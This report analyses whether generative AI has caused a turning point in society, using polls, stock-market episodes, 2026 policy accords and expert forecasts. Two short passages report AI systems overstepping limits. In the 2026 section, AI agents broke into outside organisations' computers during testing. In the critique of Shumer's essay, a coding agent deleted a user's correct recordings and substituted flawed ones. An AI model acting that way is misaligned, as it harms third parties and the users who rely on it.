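| 2028 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 2030 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 2032 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Between 2026 and 2028 the answers about the past stay level, although AI is still changing as many lives each year as before. By 2032 nobody reports a recent change, although AI has changed how 60% of people live. A flat or falling line in such a survey can therefore mean the change has become ordinary.

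The same question would be very good at detecting a sudden change. If all 60% had been affected during 2025, the share reporting a past effect would have jumped from 0% to 60% within a year, far more than sampling error could explain. Repeated polls should therefore reveal an abrupt, widespread change in daily life long before it is clear in productivity figures, provided that people recognise the change in their own lives.

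Questions about society are harder because nobody can observe a whole country. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of Floridians in which many people could not detect how local temperatures had changed over five years. Their sense of risk depended more on personal beliefs and political affiliation than on the actual temperature change. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that belief in global warming varies with the day's temperature. People's opinions about AI could similarly shift after a week of dramatic news, even if their lives had not changed. A jump in the share of people who think AI is transforming society is therefore weaker evidence than a jump in the share who report a change in their own work.

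Wording can have a large effect even on experts. Yudkowsky describes a survey of AI researchers in which one group gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group was asked about every occupation instead of every task, which means nearly the same thing, and gave 121 years. One commenter suggested that the second group answered later because it had first estimated when several individual occupations would be automated. If the order of questions can move a specialist's estimate by decades, a difference of a few points between two public polls with different wording means very little.

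Memory is a further problem, because people adjust quickly to new conditions and judge later change against those. People in the laboratory saw 80 years of winters on one graph and finished the study in about two minutes, whereas in ordinary life they experience one year at a time and have to remember the earlier ones. A pupil who began secondary school in 2022 has almost no experience of homework without chatbots and may find them unremarkable. Older workers may have forgotten how long it used to take to draft a report or find an answer. Researchers could avoid relying on memory by asking the same people each year to describe how they spend a working day.

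## Events proposed as the turning point

People who believe that generative AI has already changed society tend to date the change to an event they remember. The three main candidates are the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the spread of coding agents in the winter of 2025 to 2026, and the incidents, training pauses and political agreements of the summer and autumn of 2026. Each has to pass the tests of break, recognition, attribution and persistence.

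### The release of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's effect on society was easy to recognize. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and dropped the ban in May. Teachers could see without statistics that a pupil could now get an essay on almost any subject in seconds.

Measurable changes followed within months. Programmers asked far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, and words typical of chatbot writing began to spread through biomedical papers. Both changes lasted, and chatbots are by far the most likely main cause.

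But these breaks affected only particular activities, and most workplaces changed much more slowly. Any effect on young workers' jobs probably began only in 2024, and the possible upturn in American productivity only in 2025.

Like the opening of the first central power stations, the release of ChatGPT is a natural date to start counting from but a poor date for the change in society as a whole.

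### Coding agents in the winter of 2025 to 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, then writes, runs and corrects a program with little supervision. Clark (2026) gives the clearest before-and-after account of the effects of coding agents in *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture at Oxford. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, missed most of the change because he was on paternity leave from November 2025 to late February 2026.

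While he was away, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. When he returned, some colleagues no longer wrote any code and instead spent their time managing Claude and checking its work. Colleagues who had stayed at work probably experienced this as a series of small steps, whereas he could compare two points about three months apart.

He says the model had become just good enough for people to delegate much more to it. Steady improvement can change habits suddenly once checking a machine's work takes less time than doing the work yourself. Epoch AI's index of model ability shows no obvious break that winter to match the sudden change in Anthropic's working habits.

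This evidence comes from one company, which makes the tool and whose main work is software. Clark also dates the growth of AI-written code at Anthropic to early 2025, and says the way people work there changes radically every three or four months. If so, the winter was one of several changes, and someone returning from leave a year later might find another just as striking.

The wider American figures show nothing similar. Adoption of generative AI grew slightly more slowly than usual that winter, and the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI widened no faster than before. Even in software, AI tools have increased the number of finished releases far less than the amount of code.

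### "Something Big Is Happening"

The best-known announcement that a turning point had arrived is Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening", which appeared on his website on 9 February 2026. *Fortune* published a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). The original drew more than 80 million views within days, according to a reply by Losey (2026), *Something Big Is Happening*. The social network X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read the essay.

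Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that makes AI writing software. He thinks AI is now where Covid was in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and warnings still seemed exaggerated, about three weeks before the whole world changed. His main evidence is his own job. He tells the AI in plain English what app to build, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to a finished product that usually needs no corrections. A couple of months earlier, he still had to guide the AI and edit its work. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and many others to have the same experience soon, and cites predictions of one to five years from people who build the systems.

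He describes a more gradual change than the comparison with Covid suggests. He likens it to realising that rising water has reached your chest, rather than to a light switch, so the recognition is sudden but the process is slow. He also expects AI's new abilities to take some time to "ripple through the economy". He gives little support to the first candidate, because he tells readers who were unimpressed when they tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 that they were right.

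Pavón criticizes the comparison with Covid in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. A virus spreads whatever institutions do, but companies have to choose an AI system, buy it, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for its mistakes. This is largely the gradualists' argument about the steps between invention and use. Covid also changed daily life in three weeks in large part because governments ordered schools and offices to close, and no government has ordered its citizens to use AI.

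In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that Shumer offers no data to show that AI can build complex apps without errors. Shumer also cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, without mentioning that the best-known figure is the length at which a system succeeds only half the time. If each attempt is independent, a system with that success rate will complete three such tasks in a row only one time in eight.

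He cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding agent sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted her correct recordings of English speech sounds and replaced them with AI-generated versions that were all subtly wrong. He also cites an earlier METR study in which programmers sometimes believed AI had made them more productive when it had slowed them down. This finding is a serious problem for an essay that relies so heavily on its author's impressions of his own work.

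Yet Marcus concedes that something had changed. A friend who is a skilled programmer told him that, for the past couple of months, you could give a system a description, leave it alone and sometimes get the right answer. This concession is better evidence than Shumer's enthusiasm because Marcus was arguing against Shumer's essay.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), who are enthusiastic about AI, offered another criticism in *Something big is happening in AI*. They agree that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but object that comparing it to a pandemic is bound to create fear. They argue that, unlike with a pandemic, anyone with a smartphone can decide what to do with AI. Both are affiliated with the Abundance Institute and oppose tight restrictions on AI, which gives them a reason to dislike alarming essays. Because they and Marcus agree on the narrower point, a real change in coding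 is fairly well supported, but its spread to other occupations remains a forecast.

### The fall in software shares

Shumer also mentioned the stock market, where investors had just wiped about $1 trillion off the value of software companies. Few data series connected with AI contain a drop that is so easy to date. Singh reported in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption* that by 5 February the S&P 500 software and services index was on track to have lost more than $950 billion since 28 January. Bloomberg Government reported that shares in software, financial services and asset management lost $285 billion on 3 February alone.

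The cause is harder to establish. The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) names as one trigger of the fall on 3 February Anthropic's release of plug-ins for its office agent, Claude Cowork, to automate legal, sales and marketing work. That explanation fits the report in Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) that the selling began with legal software and data companies before it spread.

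But Anthropic launched the plug-ins on 30 January, two days after the $950 billion loss began. *US software stocks tumble as AI trade reshapes markets* (Ahmed and Krauskopf, 2026) reported that software shares had also trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points over three months. Some investors were moving their money into other sectors, including energy. The plug-ins may explain why the fall was so steep on one day, but they cannot have started it.

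Later in February, Citrini Research's report "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" argued that large businesses would use AI to build their own software. The report came out on a Sunday and caused many software shares to fall sharply on the Monday, but they then rose for three days as other commentators argued that AI would help software companies, according to FXStreet's *Despite NASDAQ sell-off, software stocks recoup losses on Thursday* (2026). No industry's business changes that much in a week. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect in the future, so a sudden fall means those expectations have changed, and they may differ greatly from what has happened so far.

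The fall in software stocks did not last either. The average software stock in the S&P 500 fell 27% between the end of 2025 and 10 April, while the index fell only 7% at its worst, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026). Company results were broadly fine throughout. By early June, one large software fund had risen nearly 42% from its April low, according to CNA's *Software stocks bounce back* (2026). On 6 October, the software and services index reached its highest level since November 2025, according to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026).

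Investors have not regained their earlier confidence, though. At the start of the year, the typical software share cost about 27 times the company's forecast annual profit. By the time of Hargreaves Lansdown's review, that multiple had fallen to about 17, slightly below its level in April. Much of the recovery in prices therefore came from higher profit forecasts. Cybersecurity shares were up 66% for the year, while makers of design tools traded at lower multiples than in April. One strategist quoted by CNA expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be available to run coding agents.

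### The summer and autumn of 2026

The third candidate began with AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press.

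On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On 25 September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

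Recognition was immediate, and AI was plainly the cause. It is much less clear which measured trend shows a break. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure because it depends on how carefully companies search their records and how willing they are to publish what they find. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, so the clustering of disclosures partly reflects when people looked. It is also unknown whether the change will last, since most of the political measures were only a few weeks old in early October.

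So far this is a change in the politics of AI more than in society. Company leaders and governments are behaving differently, and the economists' July statement is part of the same shift in opinion. But neither the accord nor the dialogue has noticeably changed how most people work or study. Political changes can eventually affect everyday life, as the bans on ozone-damaging chemicals did.

For AI, though, political success might make sudden social change less likely. If companies released more powerful models more slowly, employers and schools would have longer to adjust to each one. Historians could then date a turning point in AI policy to September 2026 without finding a comparable one in everyday life.

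### A threshold that nobody noticed

Altman had claimed more than a year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, that the decisive moment was already past: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and a traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it. Fortune (2025) reported in June that people on social media were hotly debating the claim.

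His argument depends on how little had visibly changed. Robots were not walking the streets, most people did not talk to AI all day, and the approach of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) was "much less weird" than he thought it should be. He attributes this to how quickly people adjust. People who are amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon ask when it will write a good novel.

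His evidence that the takeoff had begun is that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that researchers were using AI to do AI research. He calls this use of AI in research a "larval version" of self-improvement, and accepts that it is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

Altman also says that technological progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is really "one smooth curve". If that curve is exponential, no point on it stands out as the start of a takeoff, so there is no more reason to pick June 2025 than June 2023 or June 2027. He could defend the date by naming a process that became impossible to stop around then, but his essay gives no way to test whether any process did.

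In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people have not become used to AI but are ignoring it. If he is right, they could be surprised all at once when it reaches their own jobs, which they would have little reason to be if they had already adjusted to it. The polls of February 2026 are consistent with both explanations, because many AI users did not use it every day.

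The newsletter Faster, Please! reads the essay as a political attempt to calm a wary public, and cites a Pew finding that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. It still has some sympathy for the gradual view, because earlier technologies raised productivity slowly.

Nate Silver, the American statistician and election forecaster, has replied that the change will not be gentle. The disagreement is partly about harm, which is separate from speed, since a change can be too gradual to date precisely and still be very painful. Altman himself expects "whole classes of jobs going away", and people in those jobs would be unlikely to call the change gentle even if it took twenty years.

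### Comparing the candidates

The table treats the fall in software shares separately from the change in software work, because they did not last equally well.

| Candidate | Break | Recognition | Attribution to AI | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Clear in some writing and online forums | Immediate | Strong | Yes |
| Coding agents, winter 2025–26 | Reported in software work, absent from wider data | Fast among programmers, disputed elsewhere | Strong | Probable |
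| Software shares, early 2026 | Clear | Immediate | Partial | Prices recovered, valuations did not |
| Incidents and agreements, summer and autumn 2026 | In politics, with no good series | Immediate | Strong | Too early to judge |
| Altman's threshold, by June 2025 | None identified | Claimed by insiders | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |

Judgements like these depend heavily on when they are made. In April 2026, the fall in software shares looked like some of the best evidence that AI was overturning an industry. By October, analysts were telling reporters that the evidence had not justified so much fear. They had six more months of prices and profits to go on, and another bad year for software companies could make the investors who sold in February look farsighted again.

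The press also chooses which events people hear about. Traders and journalists called the fall in software shares the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's term for software sold by subscription. They had no name for the recovery, which was nearly as large. Similarly, an essay by a programmer astonished by AI could get tens of millions of views, while a programmer who had spent an ordinary week fixing the AI's mistakes had much less to write about.

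Most of the people who describe these events have something to gain. Shumer makes AI products, and Clark and Altman lead companies that need investors to believe that AI is important. Marcus, a prominent critic of such claims, would lose some of his reputation if he were wrong. Hargreaves Lansdown, a stockbroker whose review contains useful figures, had called the February fall an opportunity and later reported that the data supported its view. Their accounts may still be true, but records that nobody created to win an argument, such as the number of questions on Stack Overflow, deserve more weight.

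## How forecasters would judge it

Two people could agree on every fact about 2035 and still disagree about whether AI had caused a turning point by then, if they hadn't agreed beforehand what would count as one. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding how a question came out. Without them, nobody can score a forecast, and people have less reason to be careful if their forecasts will never be scored.

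Forecasters have tried three kinds of rule for judging AI's effect on society. A statistical threshold, such as 30% growth in a year, leaves little room for opinion but misses whatever the statistic does not cover. A vote by a future panel can take everything into account, but forecasters have to predict how the panel will vote as well as what will happen. A rating on a scale, which might compare AI with electricity or agriculture, describes the size of a change better than any single statistic, but someone still has to choose the rating.

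### Growth thresholds

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community estimate. Its question *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) has the strictest threshold. Users forecast the first year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any previous year. The comparison with the earlier peak rules out recoveries. If a war halved world output, output could grow by 40% the next year and still be far below the old peak.

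The latest available median is October 2059, according to a copy of the site's figures that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026. The middle half of the forecast runs from August 2038 to 2134. The same copy gives a median of May 2040 for Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023).

"Transformative AI" is less precise than a growth rate. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some people use the term for changes like those electricity brought and others for more drastic ones. For a related question, Metaculus quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as software that affects the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. World economic growth rose roughly tenfold during that period, from about 0.1% to 1% a year. A tenfold rise today would mean growth of about 30% a year, so Cotra's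 definition and the growth threshold describe a similar proportional change.

Yet the two medians are 19 years apart. The questions use different definitions and attracted different people, which may explain much of the difference. Forecasters may also expect a long delay between building such an AI and seeing its full effect on output, although when Metaculus asked how many years would separate human-level AI from a 25% jump in world output, the median was only about four.

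Forecasters can give inconsistent answers even about the same threshold. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that world output would not pass the 130% mark by 1 January 2043. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 84% chance of winning, which implies a 16% chance of the jump. The open-ended question implies a 25% chance by August 2038, more than four years earlier. Only 37 people had answered the question about the bet, compared with 114 for the open-ended one, and the two forecasts were 14 months apart. Still, the exact medians deserve little weight.

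One year of extraordinary growth would be enough to pass the 130% mark. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) requires more sustained growth, because one year at 30% and nine at 3% average less than 6%. The median forecast was December 2052, from only 36 forecasters.

None of these thresholds distinguishes a sudden change from a gradual one. If growth rose by one percentage point a year, it would take 27 years to go from 3% to 30%. Forecasters could then say exactly which year growth reached 30%, even though that year would feel much like the one before.

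### Predicting how a panel will vote

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The survey also includes members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The institute began the survey in the summer of 2025 with a question about how capable AI would be at the end of 2030.

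LEAP described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress and asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description in 2030 as the best match. With rapid progress, AI would write prize-worthy novels, finish years of research in days or weeks, and outcompete any human programmer. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, and the institute reported these figures as the chances of each.

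A writer known as titotal objected that this confused three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would pick "rapid", which is what LEAP had asked.

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it does happen and 20% to do so if it doesn't. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, her expected penalty for an answer *a* is

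0.23 × (0.90 − a)² + 0.77 × (0.20 − a)²

This is smallest when *a* is the weighted average of the two possible vote shares:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

If the penalty equals the size of the error, she should give the vote share she thinks more likely, 20%. Raising her answer by one point would bring it closer to the vote in 23% of cases and further from it in 77%. The table compares these answers with her actual belief.

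| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36% | 0.087 | 0.248 |

Her belief of 23% is not the best answer under either rule. LEAP used squared error, so she should have said 36%. (titotal's own figure is 35%, because he counts whole panellists.)

The calculation also works backwards, from an expert's answer to her belief. If she had the same opinion of the panel and carefully arrived at an answer of 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. If she instead expected 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none, the same answer would imply a belief of 33%. The published average is therefore weak evidence of what experts believed, even if they all did the arithmetic correctly.

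Most respondents probably didn't answer the question as written. The descriptions took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted he had misread the question. Many others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report was accidentally close to the truth.

Yarrow Bouchard first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard compares the survey's question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard finds it unclear what someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should say. If forecasts are scored by squared error, that person should say 51%, because volcanologists would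 all agree on whether the volcano had erupted. So this kind of question measures belief well when the outcome will be obvious, though a panel is hardly necessary in that case.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the method because the institute wants to identify good forecasters, and it cannot score an opinion about "rapid progress" unless someone judges what happened. He also trusts a panel's judgement more than any individual's. A stubborn panellist might call progress rapid whatever happened, but could still predict accurately how his colleagues would vote. Karger added that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

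But titotal's reply to the point about stubborn panellists is convincing. A forecaster who predicts that half the panel will vote "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panel will vote almost at random, and the prediction doesn't show which. titotal would ask forecasters for their own probability first, then add questions about the panel that the institute can score.

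A later LEAP question is clearer. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the chance would reach 50% only after that year.

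### Whether "slow" was slow enough

Bouchard also objects to the scenario descriptions. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI could complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for a future in which AI barely improved. Bouchard thinks calling such an advanced scenario "slow" could anchor their answers by making them treat it as the least that could happen.

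Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached it. He accepted that wording affects surveys, but said "best matching" was meant to include futures with less progress than the slow scenario.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from putting programming, music and household robots in the same description. AI can be well ahead of that description in programming and behind it in household robots, so respondents have to decide which matters more. The author's reply also means that the 28% for slow progress was not a forecast that AI would achieve everything on the list. To measure any anchoring, the institute could give half of a new sample a version with a "little progress" option and compare the answers.

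### Rating AI against past technologies

LEAP's other broad question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 is "technology of the epoch", such as the rise of humans.

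The table shows the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave for AI reaching each level by 2040. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | 24% | 23% |
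| 10, technology of the epoch | 11% | 8.5% |
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |

Both groups therefore think AI is about twice as likely as not to matter at least as much as electricity. The public expects AI to matter less. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the public's average level rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

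In 2025, the largest group of these superforecasters, 38%, considered level 7 the most likely. By 2026, the largest group, 43%, chose level 8. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

These averages can make the shift look more uniform than it was. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. The difference between those last two groups could easily be due to chance. The averages also treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, an assumption made for convenience rather than based on measurement.

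A high rating would not imply a turning point, since agriculture ranks above electricity but took thousands of years to spread.

### What economists expect from powerful AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of how those abilities would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

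They described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 in terms similar to LEAP's. With moderate progress, AI could do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots could wash dishes as quickly as people. With rapid progress, AI would surpass people in most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people would use it.

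Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13% and the public 18%. Respondents again predicted which description an expert panel would choose, so part of titotal's criticism applies here too. But they gave probabilities for the outcome, which are easier to interpret than vote shares.

They also forecast annual growth in US output, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. These are the median forecasts.

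| Group | 2025–2029 overall | 2025–2029 with rapid progress | 2045–2049 overall | 2045–2049 with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist would expect growth to rise only about a percentage point above its average of about 2.4% in the five years to 2025. Economists mainly cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, along with an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips. An acceleration of that size would take years to confirm, as it did in the 1990s.

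Employment might change more visibly. With rapid AI progress, the median economist expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Without that assumption, the forecasts are 61% and 58.3%. The share fell from 63.3% to 60.1% between February and April 2020 because of the pandemic. The fall forecast by 2030 with rapid progress is about the same size, but it would be much less obvious because it would be spread over five years.

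Economists were far less certain about growth under rapid AI progress than their median forecasts suggest. Their typical 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. At 1%, the economy would grow slowly despite extraordinarily capable machines, while at 7% output would double about every ten years.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy of 2050 mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. A rough calculation makes the finding plausible. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its chance from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to the overall forecast. But if the chance is fixed at 14%, raising expected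 growth under rapid progress from 2% to 7% adds 0.7 points.

Forecasts from Metaculus users show the same disagreement. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), they put the chance of at least one year of 30% world growth within 15 years of human-level AI at 58%. The typical economist in the survey expects about a tenth of that growth rate from AI that can do most human work. The Metaculus question covers the whole world and needs only one exceptional year, but differences in wording could not explain a gap that large. The arrival of human-level AI would therefore not by itself settle whether a turning point was coming.

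The sample calls for some caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147, about 3%, completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) calls the economists in the final group "leading economists", but they were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who took part.

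Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts argued that American output might no longer be a useful measure in a radically changed world. It might be unclear, for example, whether it should include production in space. A growth threshold could therefore be hardest to apply in the kind of future it was meant to detect.

### How accurate forecasters have been so far

Most of these forecasts cannot be scored until 2030 or later, but a few narrower ones already allow a comparison. LEAP asked for the length of the longest programming task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. It used METR's measure of length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the task. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

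On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount that experts had expected over eight months. Part of the surprise came from the timing of publication, because a new model has its abilities before anyone measures them, but the forecast, which ran until December, had still started badly.

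Experts seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by years. In the first LEAP survey, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, by the end of 2030. By September 2026, more than four years before that deadline, Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in June, so the test differed from the one in the original forecast.

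American firms' predictions of their own AI adoption were about right for early 2025 and slightly too high for early 2026.

A few questions can't establish a reliable pattern, and companies predicting their own plans had an easier task than experts predicting research. But experts' underestimates of test scores don't justify raising every forecast about AI. The dispute is about whether capable machines will change the economy, and no forecast about that has come due yet.

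AI systems may eventually help forecasters judge this question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Most questions about AI's effect on society are conditional. They also concern events decades away, which neither people nor AI systems have much of a record of forecasting.

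### Writing a question about abruptness

None of the questions above is directly about whether society will change abruptly. One Metaculus question comes fairly close. Its forecasters give a 43% chance that world output will double within some four-year period before 2050. People would notice growth that fast, but output could reach that pace through decades of slow acceleration, so a doubling wouldn't show that the change was sudden. Another of the questions covers only how long after AGI a jump in output would come.

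A better question would combine a break in the data with recognition at the time. It could ask whether the United States will pass a turning point because of AI between 2027 and 2036, and resolve as "yes" if both of these conditions hold:

1. **Break.** The organisers name five monthly or quarterly series in advance, such as hours worked, output per hour, office employment, new firms and unemployment among people under 25. At least three must make half or more of their ten-year change within the same two years, and that period must end by December 2033. Each series must also change at least twice as much as in the previous decade and pass a test for a structural break.
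2. **Recognition.** Every year, pollsters ask a representative sample of adults in which year, if any, AI changed everyday life in the country most. Within 12 months of the end of the two-year period, at least half must name one of those two years. "No particular year" and "AI has not changed it much" must be among the options.

The deadline would be 31 December 2036, and the organisers would use the figures as published six months later. They would ignore later revisions, which could otherwise change the answer years after forecasters had been scored.

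Requiring half the change to happen within two years is fairly strict. On a logistic curve with growth rate r, the fastest two years account for a share of the total change equal to tanh(r/2), which rises from 0 towards 1 as r increases. At a rate of 0.6 a year, as in the adoption curves used earlier, the share is only 29%. To reach half, the rate must be about 1.1 a year, at which a technology goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about four years.

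The period has to end three years before the deadline because any fast exponential growth looks abrupt at the end of a graph. A quantity that grows by 40% a year for ten years makes 51% of its total gain in the last two. The three years also give forecasters time to see whether the change lasts.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow would have come close to meeting the break condition alone, because 53% of its fall between 2018 and 2025 happened between 2022 and 2024. But Stack Overflow is one website, and most adults never noticed the fall. Requiring three broad series to change together excludes a collapse in one activity, and asking the public excludes changes that only specialists can see.

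Meeting the two conditions wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, since a financial crisis could change the trend in all five series while people blamed AI. The organisers could add a vote by a named panel of economists on whether AI was the main cause. To avoid LEAP's mistake, they should ask forecasters for the probability that most of the panel will say yes, and ask separately for the forecasters' own opinions.

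They should also ask for a probability for each condition, because forecasters can reach the same overall answer for different reasons. Suppose one forecaster gives a break a 20% chance and thinks the public would recognise it 40% of the time, which makes her overall answer 8%. Another could reach 8% from a 10% chance of a break and an 80% chance of recognition. The first thinks a break is more likely, but that the public would be less likely to recognise it.

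The public might also agree on a date when no break had occurred, just as people have seen sudden changes in winters that were warming steadily. If the first forecaster puts the chance of that at 20% in a world without a break, it adds 0.80 × 0.20 = 16 percentage points to the probability of a turning point judged by the poll alone, bringing it to 24%. In two-thirds of those cases, the data would show no break.
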